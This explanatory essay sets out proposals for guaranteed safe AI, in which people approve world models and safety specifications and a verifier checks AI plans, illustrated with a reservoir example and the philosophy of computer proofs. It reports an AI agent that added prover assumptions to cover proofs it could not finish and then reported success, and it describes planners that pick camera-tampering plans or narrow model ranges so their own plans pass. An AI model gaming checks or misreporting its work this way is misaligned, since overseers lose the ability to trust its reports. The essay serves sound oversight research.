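# Approving world models and safety specifications instead of individual AI plans

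## What changes when people approve a model and a specification instead of a plan?

In plan review, the familiar way to decide whether an AI system may act, a person reads each plan the system proposes and accepts or rejects it. Under a family of AI safety proposals, people instead study and approve a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. A computer program then checks every plan against both, so nobody has to read the plans. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this family "guaranteed safe AI" and set out its main definitions.

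A plan in this sense can be a fixed list of steps, such as a week of water releases from a dam. It can also be a policy, a rule that picks each action based on everything the system has observed so far. The software that controls a power grid is a policy.

### The difficulty with reviewing plans

Plan review depends on the reviewer foreseeing what the plan would do, which is harder when the planner is more capable than the reviewer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that human supervision scales badly when an agent works faster than a person can review or outside the reviewer's expertise. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), that AI agents can already write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months.

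More reviewers would speed up review but would not help much with a bad plan that looks good. Alignment Forum's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a short statement of an open problem in AI safety, describes how such plans arise. Suppose developers train a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will record, then run a planning algorithm that searches for actions whose predicted recordings look good to people. Some of these action sequences may tamper with the cameras so that the screen shows happy people regardless of what is happening. The prediction model may contain information about the tampering, but the reviewer sees only the recording. Search makes this worse because an algorithm that selects plans that look good to a reviewer will also tend to select plans with flaws the reviewer misses.

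Research on scalable oversight tries to help people review more than they could unaided. In AI debate, for example, competing systems argue for and against a claim, and a person judges the arguments instead of the underlying task. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) treated oversight as a game between players of unequal ability. Using four games, including Debate and Backdoor Code, it estimated the overseer's chance of success from the general capability of both sides. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using such protocols in production, and identifies no literature on scaling human oversight itself to large volumes of AI output.

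Plan review may still work despite these problems, but all of these methods need a person, or an AI system standing in for one, to judge each output. Guaranteed safe AI is an attempt to do without that judgement.

### What people approve and what a program checks

A world model is a mathematical description of what would happen in the world if a given plan went ahead. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that it cover all the effects that bear on safety, in enough detail to express the safety specification, but it need not be complete. A safety specification is a mathematical statement, in the terms of the world model, of which outcomes are acceptable. It might set an upper limit on the probability of some harm. People give informed approval, or endorsement, to both the model and the specification before they know which plans will pass.

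The verifier is a procedure that checks whether a plan meets the specification relative to the world model. The certificate is the checkable evidence that the plan passed, such as a formal proof or a bound on the probability of failure. It covers the plan's effects only as the world model describes them.

The work divides roughly as follows.

| | Who or what produces it | Who reads it | Who or what checks it |
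|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The AI system | Nobody has to | The verifier |
| World model | Domain experts, AI systems, or both together | The people who approve it | Expert auditors, tests against data, monitoring during use |
| Safety specification | People, possibly starting from AI drafts | The people who approve it, regulators, outside observers | Human auditors, with AI help in finding counterexamples |
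| Verifier | Human programmers | Specialists | Specialists who read its code |
| Certificate | The verifier, or an AI system that searches for a proof | Nobody has to | The verifier, or a second independent checker |

Nobody has to read the certificate, because checking a proof is a mechanical task that a program can do. Finding a proof can take far more work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, a formally verified microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system). As of 2009, it had 8,700 lines of code, and the proof of its correctness took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a program of a few hundred lines can check a finished proof. They conclude that people need to understand this simple program, but not the AI system or the proof. Even an unreliable AI system can therefore search for proofs, because the checker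 rejects any invalid proof and the system has to try again.

Ammann gives Lyapunov functions as an example of certificates that are not proofs in the textbook sense. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that falls along every path a system can take, much as friction drains the energy of a swinging pendulum. If such a function exists, the system will settle down. No engineer could write one by hand for a complicated system, but an AI can learn one, and checking it takes far less work than finding it.

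A world model may be easier to understand than a plan. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the rules of chess with a policy that plays chess well. The rules are much simpler, and the same may hold in other domains, so engineers could build an interpretable world model where an interpretable policy would perform badly. Dalrymple and colleagues present this as an empirical question whose answer may differ between domains. The idea is reasonable for chess but much less obvious for a model that has to include human behaviour.

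### A worked example: the reservoir

The water level in a reservoir rises by 1 m on a normal day and by 2 m on a day with a storm. An AI system proposes to release 1 m of water a day for seven days. The safety specification allows at most a 1% chance that the level exceeds 10 m during the week.

Nobody knows the exact probability of a storm, so the world model uses a range. Each day, independently of the other days, the probability is between 5% and 15%. A plan passes only if it stays within the 1% limit for every probability in that range. This kind of model is conservative, and it can rule out plans that would have been safe.

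With 1 m going out every day, a normal day leaves the level where it was and a storm day adds 1 m. The level never falls, so the only thing that matters is how many storms arrive in the week. If p is the daily probability of a storm, the binomial formula gives the chance of exactly k storms:

P(k storms in 7 days) = C(7, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁷⁻ᵏ

Here C(7, k) is the number of ways to pick k days out of seven.

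Suppose the week begins with the water at 6 m. Four storms bring it to exactly 10 m, which is still acceptable, so an overflow takes five. Five or more storms become more likely as p goes up, which means that the worst case sits at the top of the range, p = 0.15:

- Five storms: 21 × 0.15⁵ × 0.85² ≈ 0.00115
- Six storms: 7 × 0.15⁶ × 0.85 ≈ 0.00007
- Seven storms: 0.15⁷ ≈ 0.000002

The sum is about 0.0012, or 0.12%. This is well under 1%, and the plan passes.

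Now suppose the week begins at 8 m. Three storms are enough for an overflow, and it is quicker to subtract the chances of zero, one and two storms from 1:

P(3 or more storms) = 1 − (1 − p)⁷ − 7p(1 − p)⁶ − 21p²(1 − p)⁵

- At p = 0.05: 1 − 0.6983 − 0.2573 − 0.0406 ≈ 0.004, or 0.4%
- At p = 0.15: 1 − 0.3206 − 0.3960 − 0.2097 ≈ 0.074, or 7.4%

The plan fails because the verifier has to use the worst case, and the model allows a daily storm probability of 15%. The plan meets the limit only if that probability is about 7% or lower.

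The example fits Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition fairly directly, in which a world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. The state here is the water level, the action is the day's release, and the set contains one distribution for each storm probability from 5% to 15%. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of plan and model, here the worst-case chance of overflow. The verifier computes or estimates this number, and the plan may go ahead if the result falls in a permissible range, here from 0 to 0.01. The starting water level enters the calculation as a fact about the world, so with the same release schedule and limit, whether it is 6 m or 8 m determines whether the plan may go ahead.

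The approver had to read how far the water rises on each kind of day, the range of storm probabilities, the independence assumption, the starting level, the 10 m mark and the 1% limit, but not the release schedule. This schedule is short enough to read easily, and a plan reviewer with a calculator would reach the same verdict. If a neural network instead set each day's release from the current level and the weather so far, the plan reviewer's job would be much harder. The approver would still read exactly the same few lines, and the verifier would do the extra work.

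People have done something similar on a small scale in software. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026) describes an online-banking system in which an AI wrote the code and people reviewed the specification instead of inspecting the code line by line. The specification included an invariant, a property that must hold at every stage. When the system grew from one-time to scheduled operations, the generated code became substantially longer, but the invariant and its proof did not change. This is case-study evidence, and the reviewers judged the program correct partly from its simulated output. The AI also sometimes silently dropped parts of a specification that ran past a few pages.

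### The trust base

The trust base is everything that must be right for a certificate to mean what people take it to mean. For the reservoir, it includes several things that the calculation above does not establish. These are the gauge reading on the first day, the 1 m and 2 m rises, the 15% ceiling, and the independence of one day's weather from the next. The trust base also includes the choice of 10 m and 1% as the limits that matter, the correctness of the verifier's code, and the gates' release of the amount the schedule prescribes, which the calculation does not establish either.

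Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, gives an itemised trust base for a real project. AI agents wrote a collection of security software, including encryption routines and network protocols, and an automated prover discharged 49,280 separate proof obligations. The human supervisor wrote neither code nor proof steps. Philipp's list of what the proofs leave open runs as follows:

- the specification might not match the published standard it is meant to capture;
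- the software might leak secrets through its timing, which the project tested but did not prove;
- some components, such as the source of random numbers, lie outside the prover's reach;
- the compiler that turns the source code into machine code might introduce an error;
- the tools, the test data and the tests that the agents wrote might themselves contain faults.

The worry about specifications came true in one component, where the agent swapped two fields in the recipe for deriving encryption keys. The component still met every proof obligation and the initial connection appeared to work, but the first encrypted message failed when the software communicated with an independent program. The proof was correct, but nobody had specified the property that the agent got wrong.

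In the same project, when the agent could not complete some of the required proofs, it added instructions that made the prover assume the missing facts, and then reported success. A human reviewer noticed the added assumptions. An AI system planning for the reservoir could similarly narrow the storm range until its own plan passes. The planner therefore must not approve the world model, even where AI systems help draft it.

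*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) says that formal checking "moves trust; it does not remove it". Ammann expects that as AI systems do more of the proving, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, and thinks people must understand and audit these carefully. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) observes that formal statements are hard to read too, and treats reviewing them as the one duty that remains human. How far the method extends is also unsettled. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) held that the methods then available could not give strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier AI systems, but supported further work towards such assurances.

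The person who approved the reservoir's model and specification hasn't seen next week's release schedule and knows only that, if the model is right, the chance of an overflow is at most 1%. Someone who had worked through the schedule would know that and probably more, and could have rejected it for a reason that isn't in the specification. How much do people still understand about a plan when they approve only the model and the specification? And what do they lose in their power to object and in the range of useful plans that an AI system may carry out?

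## What do the proposals ask people to understand and approve?

The main proposals all let people leave much of an AI system's work unread, but differ over whether people should still decide on the plan itself. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Drexler has people choose between plans that AI systems describe in readable form. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022), David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, has people approve a world model and a set of preferences, then vote on the policy an AI system has found. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Dalrymple co-wrote, does not include such a vote in its definition of guaranteed safe AI. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, directed first by Dalrymple and later by Ammann, originally included a human decision on each deployment. It now concentrates on verified software and on tools for writing and auditing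 formal specifications.

| Proposal | What people must understand | What people must approve | What people may leave unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | Descriptions of the leading plans | The plan that goes ahead | Discarded plans and the inner workings of the AI models |
| davidad | The world model, the formal preferences, and reports on the proposed policy | All three, the policy by a vote | The policy's neural network and the details of the formal check |
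| Dalrymple and colleagues | The world model and specification, to a degree that depends on the design, and the verifier's code | The world model and specification | The AI system, its plans and the proof |
| Safeguarded AI, 2024 | The world model, the specification and the proven guarantee | Every change to the model and specification, and each deployment | The AI controller and the proof |
| Safeguarded AI, 2026 | The specification and the assumptions around it | The same | The proof and most of the AI agents' working steps |

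### Separating the planner from the people who choose

Drexler argues against building advanced AI as a single agent that both makes plans and carries them out. Such an agent's plans stay inside it, possibly in a form nobody can interpret, so they are in effect secret. He would divide the work into roles. Several generative models, of the kind behind today's chatbots, receive a goal as a prompt and propose a variety of plans. Other models criticise and compare the proposals to help people select one. Separate agents then carry out the selected plan in small steps, with a budget and a schedule, while independent monitors follow the results so that people can revise the plan.

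Drexler's example is travel planning. An AI system suggests itineraries, the traveller picks one, and the system makes the reservations. People often use AI this way already, and he expects the pattern to work for much larger projects, such as building a factory or developing a drug. He has no objection to using a single agent for narrow tasks with quick decisions, such as driving a car or playing a board game.

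The roles are separate, but one very capable model could in principle fill all of them. Separating them improves safety partly because the planner has to hand its plan to other components to carry out, so the plan has to exist as a description they can act on. People may be able to read this description too. Drexler attaches caveats to this, but he considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection. Reviewers in his scheme can therefore reject a plan for a reason that no written rule states. Nobody has to look at the discarded proposals, which are most of what the models produce.

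It is less clear how much of a large plan anyone would read. In the discussion below the essay, one reader said there would never be enough people to oversee every machine if nanomachines were used to reverse ageing. Another replied that the instructions would probably run to terabytes and that people could not check any of them, so other AI systems would have to. Drexler's scheme has no mathematical world model or proof, so the person approving a plan of this size would rely on a summary and the judgement of the AI critics.

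### The Open Agency Architecture, step by step

davidad's design replaces most of the critics' judgement with a formal check. He published it shortly before Drexler's essay appeared, but Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), trace its name and many of its main ideas to Drexler. Their explanation of the design, which Dalrymple proofread, is easier to follow than the original.

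The goal was extremely ambitious. davidad wanted an AI system that would help end the "acute risk period", roughly the years in which somebody could build an AI that causes a global catastrophe, without creating catastrophic risks of its own. The work proceeds as follows:

1. **Agenda.** A system helps human representatives agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation.
2. **Modellers.** AI services turn scientific data and human ideas into a formal world model. People review the results much as programmers review each other's code, and comment in ordinary language. Some modellers look for mistakes by generating trajectories (possible histories of the modelled world) that the model allows but people would find very surprising. For the reservoir, this might be a week of seven storms in the dry season, which the model allows because it ignores the time of year.
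3. **Elicitors.** Other AI services help people express what they want in the formal language of the world model. Some of them look for trajectories that satisfy every stated preference and that people would nevertheless strongly reject. The reservoir might stay below 10 m all week because the gates release the water onto a town downstream. People would then know that their specification had to mention the town.
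4. **Version control.** A record like the one programmers keep for software tracks every edit to the world model and which stakeholders have reviewed it. It also shows where people defer to one another and where they agree to disagree. A second record does the same for preferences, which may need rewriting when the world model changes.
5. **Planning and checking.** A learning algorithm searches for policies that do well under different weightings of the preferences. A verified simulator looks for ways in which each policy could go wrong. AI systems can speed up this check but cannot affect whether its result is correct.
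6. **Bargaining solver.** A program calculates how much each stakeholder would gain from each policy and selects one as a compromise.
7. **Review.** Stakeholders decide together whether this policy is ready to deploy.

Suppose that farmers and townspeople both depend on the reservoir, and that the bargaining solver is comparing three policies that have passed the formal check. On a common scale, policy A is worth 8 to the farmers and 2 to the town, policy B is worth 6 to each, and policy C is worth 5 to each. The solver discards C because B is better for both groups. A and B are both Pareto-optimal, which means that no available policy would make one group better off without making the other worse off. davidad does not specify a rule for choosing between them. One standard rule, the Nash bargaining solution, multiplies the groups' gains over what they would get without an agreement. If both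 would get nothing without one, A scores 8 × 2 = 16 and B scores 6 × 6 = 36, so B goes forward. People have to approve the preferences behind these numbers, and presumably the rule as well, because a different rule could have selected A.

In this early design, the selected policy still needs the stakeholders' agreement, even though it has passed the formal check and everyone has had a chance to review the model and preferences behind it. Stakeholders receive reports on the policy and on what is likely to happen to the world without it, then decide by a weighted majority vote or by another procedure that a weighted majority prefers. Voters don't have to read the neural network that encodes the policy, but they learn what the policy is likely to do. They may vote against it for a reason that nobody wrote into the preferences, though the objection counts only if enough others share it. How useful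 this safeguard is depends on whether voters notice problems that the formal preferences missed.

Kolly and Segerie describe further checks on the policy before deployment. People would try to make it fail (red teaming) and would study the inner workings of its neural network. Dalrymple thought that studying the network might be unnecessary if the formal check worked, but he expected at least one stakeholder to insist on it. People could also delete the policy after deployment and start the process again.

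### The two sufficiency hypotheses

All this assumes that people can understand what they approve. davidad stated this assumption as two hypotheses. One of them, the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis, is that developers could train a "purely descriptive/predictive" infra-Bayesian world model that covers the important processes in enough detail and accurately enough for people to use it to end the acute risk period. The model must also be "fully understood by a collection of humans", in the way people understand existing science.

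"Infra-Bayesian" here mainly means that the model uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, as the reservoir model did for storms. A purely descriptive model predicts what will happen and contains no judgement about what would be good. "A collection of humans" means that nobody has to understand the whole model alone. Kolly and Segerie expect people to verify it line by line, and the version-control system records who has checked which part. davidad compares this with code review at Google, where he says at least three people have reviewed each of several billion lines.

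The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis, which is about preferences, holds that there is a set of features that people can understand, each describing a finite trajectory of the world model. If every feature is close to 0, people have good reason to expect a "high probability of existential safety". The hypothesis also holds that technologies within the reach of science can very likely bring all the features to 0.

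A feature is a number that a program can calculate from a trajectory. For the reservoir, it could be how far the water rises above 10 m at its highest point during the week, so 0 means no overflow. For the whole world, the features would have to cover whatever could destroy humanity or do comparable damage. In his statement, davidad notes a simplification: during an initial period, while the AI system builds infrastructure on a planetary scale, only the effects of its own actions on the features would count.

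The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis requires much less than a complete theory of what people value. Kolly and Segerie illustrate this with an example from Dalrymple. Someone who knows nothing about music can still be confident that a concert will not damage their hearing if the sound stays below 80 decibels. Most of the preferences in the design are limits of this kind, such as not raising anyone's probability of dying. Dalrymple also wanted a minimum of good outcomes, such as everyone keeping enough resources for at least their previous standard of living.

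The design also assumes that formal checking will become practical for policies of this size and that developers can train capable AI systems to work within time limits. davidad considered all four assumptions quite plausible, and thought that if one was false, people would find out before deployment. Kolly and Segerie were less sure that experts could review the world model. They reported a claim by Vanessa Kosoy, who commented on their draft, that only three people in the world fully understood the main series of writings on infra-Bayesianism.

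### Levels of human audit in guaranteed safe AI

In March 2024, Dalrymple added a note to the 2022 post calling it largely outdated. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which appeared two months later, covers a family of designs instead of a single architecture. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for the world model, the specification and the verifier by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The scale runs from 0 to 5 for world models, 0 to 7 for specifications and 0 to 10 for verifiers. The following levels give people something to write, read or judge.

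| Component | Level | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| World model | 2 | Test whether a machine-learned model gives enough weight to particular models made by people, such as those in the scientific literature |
| World model | 3 | Fully audit the causal models, which machine learning may have helped to generate |
| Specification | 1 | Judge the system's safety directly, as a panel |
| Specification | 3 | Write specifications by hand for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
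| Specification | 5 | Audit every part of a specification that AI has put together |
| Specification | 6 | Write comprehensive specifications by hand, with substantial effort |
| Verifier | 10 | Read, understand and check the proof |

Options that involve more human reading sometimes rank lower. The panel of human judges, the option closest to ordinary plan review, ranks just above having no specification at all. For the world model, a full audit by domain experts is only level 3. At level 4, a formal proof shows that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 has no world model because the specification has to hold in every possible world, so people approve only the specification.

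At some levels, people can also approve a statement without being able to inspect all of its meaning. At level 4 of the specification scale, the top of the specification is written in logic, but neural networks determine what some of its words refer to. An auditor could read the rule "nobody is harmed" and still not know which situations the network would classify as harm. Level 5 avoids this by having people audit all the parts.

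On the verifier scale, level 9 requires a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds that the proof must be short enough for people to read and check. In a footnote to level 10, Dalrymple and colleagues say that level 9 is enough for formal proofs, because people need to understand only the simple verifier code. This applies only to checking the proof. People must still understand the world model and specification well enough to know what the proof establishes.

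For a self-driving car, for example, people might read a "rulebook" of driving rules, some of which take priority over others, and a shorter set of core rules for situations the designers did not cover. They would also read the world model, which describes the other road users, the weather and the rest of the car's equipment. They would not have to read the neural networks that perceive the road and steer. During each journey, monitors would check whether the world model's assumptions still held and switch to a backup system if they did not.

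The other road users are the hard part of this model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour can be both easy to interpret and highly accurate. They suggest that the model list a set of things each person might do, and that the verifier check the specification against all of them. The auditor then has to judge whether the set is wide enough, which is probably easier than judging whether a detailed prediction of human behaviour is correct.

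Unlike davidad's earlier design, the 2024 definition does not include a vote on the policy. It calls for a specification that expresses society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. A system can meet the definition even if nobody can interpret the system. An organisation could add a vote, but the guarantee would not depend on that vote.

### Safeguarded AI before and after its change of course

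In early 2024, Dalrymple, Ammann's predecessor as director of the ARIA programme, published its first thesis. It proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI-assisted process that would let an autonomous system into use only with a proven limit on its probability of causing harm. Trust in that proof would depend on the world model, so teams of people would have to audit the model, which would need to be in a language they could understand. People would also review every change to the model and the specification before it took effect.

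The plan called for AI systems of roughly human ability to help write the models and specifications that people would read. It allowed systems far more capable than people to search for proofs or control the final system, because a simple program would check their work. Limiting the first group makes sense as a precaution, since a strongly superhuman assistant might be able to write a model with an error that no auditor would find.

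Dalrymple's 2024 thesis also includes a sample specification. Slightly simplified, it reads:

P(someone is harmed if the AI controller acts, and would not have been harmed if it did nothing) < 10⁻⁴

The AI may have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming anyone who would have been safe without it. To approve this requirement, people need to know how the world model defines harm, what "doing nothing" means for this system, and why 1 in 10,000 is an acceptable limit. The AI controller is a variable to be filled in later with a neural network, which the approvers never have to inspect.

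Groups of stakeholders would still deliberate about acceptable risks and then make a go/no-go decision about every new deployment, release or publication. Dalrymple called this step the sociotechnical gate. The software would show them the proven guarantees, including the limit on the probability of harm, and some sample trajectories as examples of what might happen. They would know less than someone who had studied the controller, but more than they could learn from the certificate alone.

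ARIA changed course before anyone had built the complete gatekeeper. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the gatekeeper needed would arrive without ARIA's help. The programme had been about to choose a team to develop them, and he thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed. ARIA stopped the selection and broadened its plans for the toolkit, which would now also help people verify software and hardware and oversee long research projects carried out by AI systems.

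Ammann reports in the May 2026 thesis that the £18m meant for this work went to the toolkit instead. Her second reason for the change is that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. Her programme also cancelled a planned round of projects on physical systems. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI while high-risk systems were not yet openly available, but that hope had turned out to be mistaken.

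The sociotechnical gate was part of the cancelled machine-learning work. The toolkit part of the programme still serves some of the gate's purpose by funding research on how different groups can deliberate about acceptable risks and specifications. Ammann wants specifications to come close to what the affected public would endorse on reflection. She does not mention go/no-go decisions on individual deployments in her thesis. Whoever uses a verified system could still make those decisions, but the stated plan no longer includes them.

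Much of the human work now lies in the specifications and the assumptions around them, where Ammann expects trust to concentrate. She wants the programme to develop tools that help people write a specification by moving back and forth between ordinary language, diagrams and formal statements. Other tools would help people put into words what they know but have never written down, or what several organisations each know in part. Auditing tools would look for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, much as davidad's modellers and elicitors were meant to do in 2022. Ammann also wants tools that point people to the most important decisions and show where a choice came from. She hopes that a small team could then oversee a much larger fleet of AI agents. These are still aims, and the thesis contains no measurements of how well people audit with such tools.

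Ammann's programme is due to end in late 2027, and its applications now focus on cybersecurity. In a May 2026 call for proposals, it asked teams to build critical software and prove its main security properties. Each team must state its specification and its threat model, which describes what an attacker can do. The work runs in eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building and verifying the software, and an independent red team that has watched the whole process then has a week to try to break it. In the last week, the builders study the red team's report and agree on the next target with ARIA. Safeguarded AI has since backed eight such projects with £22m, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

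The programme includes a red team because people may have approved the wrong specification. The call for proposals acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete, that a threat model may leave out real attacks, and that other assumptions may fail when the software is in use. The people who approve these projects also have much less to understand than davidad's stakeholders would have had. The programme's argument for verified software excludes attacks that rely on deceiving people, wrongly configured systems, compromised suppliers or physical leaks from the hardware. That leaves mostly the behaviour of code on a machine, which people can describe far more completely than a power grid or a society.

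## What can someone know about a plan without reading it?

A person who reads a plan carefully can learn its steps, why they work, what will result, which harms the plan excludes and sometimes why the planner chose it over the alternatives. Someone who has approved a world model and a specification, and receives only a certificate, learns that the plan keeps the probability of the specified harms below a stated level. From this they can infer a little about the results, but nothing about the steps, why they work or why the planner chose this plan. They can recover part of this by asking the world model questions, especially if they choose the questions themselves.

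### Reading the schedule or only the certificate

In the reservoir example, a normal day adds 1 m of water, a stormy day adds 2 m, and the chance that the water level exceeds 10 m must be at most 1%. Suppose the level is 6 m at the start of the week. The AI system submits a schedule, the verifier passes it, and the approver sees the certificate but not the schedule.

The approver can't work out the plan's steps, because many schedules would have passed. The actual plan releases 1 m a day, but a plan that released 1.5 m a day would pass too, since even seven storms in a row would only bring the water to 9.5 m.

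These two plans are safe for different reasons. The 1 m schedule is safe because five storms in a week are very unlikely. Under the 1.5 m schedule, the water level falls on every normal day, and a week is too short for storms to fill the reservoir. The approver knows that one explanation of this kind must be true but doesn't know which one.

The approver does know that the water will probably stay at or below 10 m. Dalrymple and colleagues note that without a world model a verifier could check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, so even this knowledge depends on having one. But the approver knows almost nothing about how far below 10 m the water will be. It ends the week at 6 m under the 1 m schedule and 2.5 m under the 1.5 m schedule, plus 1 m for every storm in either case, and that difference would matter a great deal to farmers who need the water in August.

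The approver may know more about the harms that the specification rules out than someone who reads the plan. A person reading the schedule still has to calculate how likely five storms are and which storm probability is the worst case. The verifier has already done this for the whole range of storm probabilities. If a neural network sets the releases, someone who reads its millions of numbers probably won't know how likely an overflow is, while the approver has an upper limit on that probability that they can rely on. The limit covers only the harms in the specification and helps only if the approver has understood the specification correctly.

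The certificate doesn't show why the planner preferred this plan, because the verifier compares each plan with a limit, not with other plans. This is partly deliberate. Dalrymple and colleagues rule out specifications that reward better outcomes without end, because they want a system to be able to satisfy its specification completely and have no reason to keep optimising against it. All plans within the limit therefore pass equally, and the planner chooses between them by some other standard that the approver may never see. Reading the schedule wouldn't reveal this standard either. Plan review supplies it only when reviewers can compare several plans, as in Drexler's scheme.

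### A proof that nobody can follow

Philosophers of mathematics have debated a similar gap since the 1970s, when a computer helped to prove the four-colour theorem. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map of connected countries so that no two neighbours have the same colour. To prove it, mathematicians suppose that some maps need a fifth colour and take the smallest such map. They then list arrangements of countries, at least one of which must appear in this map. They show that if the map contains any of these arrangements, four colours are enough for it, which contradicts the assumption.

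Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) describes the history of this list. Alfred Kempe tried to complete the proof in 1879 with only six arrangements, and it took 11 years for anyone to notice that his argument failed for one of them. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken succeeded in 1976 with 1,482 arrangements, too many to check without a computer. A 1997 proof needed only 633. The latest, from March 2026, needs 8,202 but gives a much faster method of colouring maps. Most people can follow the general method in a few minutes, but nobody works through all the cases by hand.

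The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs his argument. Proofs traditionally convince people, can be written in a formal language, and are surveyable, which roughly means that a person can look through and check them. The four-colour proof is convincing and formalisable but not surveyable. Trusting it depends partly on trusting a machine, and the evidence that the machine is reliable is empirical. Tymoczko concluded that the computer had brought experiments into mathematics, along with the kind of error they are prone to.

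Other philosophers thought he had exaggerated. Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. He argued that a proof too hard for him to follow is still a proof in the ordinary sense, whether a mathematician or a computer wrote it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that long calculations have always had an empirical side, whoever does them. Dag Prawitz accepted that people know the theorem only through experience, but pointed out that a computer's report of a proof can be more trustworthy than a person's. Appel recalled that at an early talk, people over forty would not believe a proof by computer, while people under forty would not believe one with 700 pages of hand calculations.

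Tymoczko used "surveyable" loosely, sometimes for seeing a whole proof at a glance and sometimes for checking every step. Secco and Pereira suggest borrowing O. Bradley Bassler's distinction between local and global surveyability. A proof is locally surveyable if someone can check each step, and globally surveyable if someone can grasp why steps of this kind are enough to prove the theorem. Certificates for AI plans can be globally surveyable in a limited sense. The approver can't check hundreds of thousands of lines of proof, but can understand why a plan must meet the specification, relative to the model, if a correct checker has accepted the proof. Mathematicians understand more about the proof of the four-colour theorem because they also know its strategy, whereas an AI system may find a proof whose strategy nobody knows.

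The approver has read neither the proof nor the plan it concerns, whereas even a beginner in mathematics can see what a theorem is about. *Some Thoughts and a Proposal in the Philosophy of Mathematics* gives the example of a very large prime number, 2^24,036,583 − 1. A seventh-grader can see which number this is and understand the claim that it is prime without having any idea how anyone proved it.

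The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys described this kind of ignorance more generally. He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about it that matters for knowledge. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to ever know all of those things. The reservoir schedule is opaque to the approver in the weaker sense, because seeing seven numbers would remove the opacity. A large neural network that controls a power grid may be essentially opaque to everyone. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning doesn't come from the limits of the person looking. If he is right, training better reviewers would not remove it.

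Whether opacity matters depends on what someone wants to know. The approver doesn't need to read the schedule to know that the overflow risk is at most 1%, but does need good reason to rely on the trust base. To know why the risk is so low, they need to read the schedule, or at least know how the releases respond to the weather.

### Knowing that a plan is safe and understanding why

Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, but a bare certificate doesn't provide it on any of the main accounts. On the traditional view, someone who knows that an eclipse happened comes to understand why by learning its causes. *Understanding as knowledge of causes* (Grimm, 2014) defends a version of this view in which people understand the causal relationships themselves, not just a sentence about them. A certificate gives the approver a reason to believe that the reservoir won't overflow, but doesn't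 show them the pattern of releases that prevents an overflow.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes a more demanding group of accounts, in which understanding is an ability. Catherine Elgin and Henk de Regt hold that people who understand something can apply it to new cases and draw new conclusions. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and predict how changing one part will affect the others. Similarly, someone who understands why the 1 m schedule works can say what an extra storm would do, while the approver would have to go back to the verifier to find out.

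Philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires special abilities. Kareem Khalifa, for instance, thinks the abilities involved are the ordinary ones that scientists use when they test explanations. Philosophers also disagree about whether one person can pass understanding to another by telling them something. Myles Burnyeat thought that telling doesn't pass on understanding the way it passes on knowledge, while Grimm gives the example of someone who arrives late and explains why with the word "traffic". Neither dispute gives a reason to think that a bare certificate conveys understanding of a plan, because "the verifier passed it", unlike "traffic", doesn't name a cause.

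A proof can also be short enough to read and still fail to explain anything. The philosopher Marc Lange has a neat example of this. On a calculator keypad, choose any row, column or main diagonal, type its three digits in either direction, then type them again in reverse, as in 123321 or 357753. The result is always divisible by 37. There are only sixteen such numbers, so you can prove this by dividing each of them by 37, but you will probably still wonder why it works. A second proof starts from the fact that the three digits are equally spaced. Call them a, a + d and a + 2d. The six-digit number is then:

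100,001a + 10,010(a + d) + 1,100(a + 2d) = 1,221 × (91a + 10d)

Since 1,221 is 33 × 37, every such number is divisible by 37. A person can read and check both proofs, but only the algebra shows what the result depends on. Likewise, the most readable kind of certificate, at the top level of Dalrymple and colleagues' verifier scale, would not necessarily explain why a plan is safe, because it might just go through the cases.

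The four-colour theorem still lacks an explanation that satisfies mathematicians, including two who helped prove it and don't doubt that it is true. Thomas, who worked on the 1997 proof, wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the theorem was "not yet fully understood". Carsten Thomassen, who worked on the 2026 proof, told Quanta Magazine that he would never stop thinking about a proof that doesn't need a computer.

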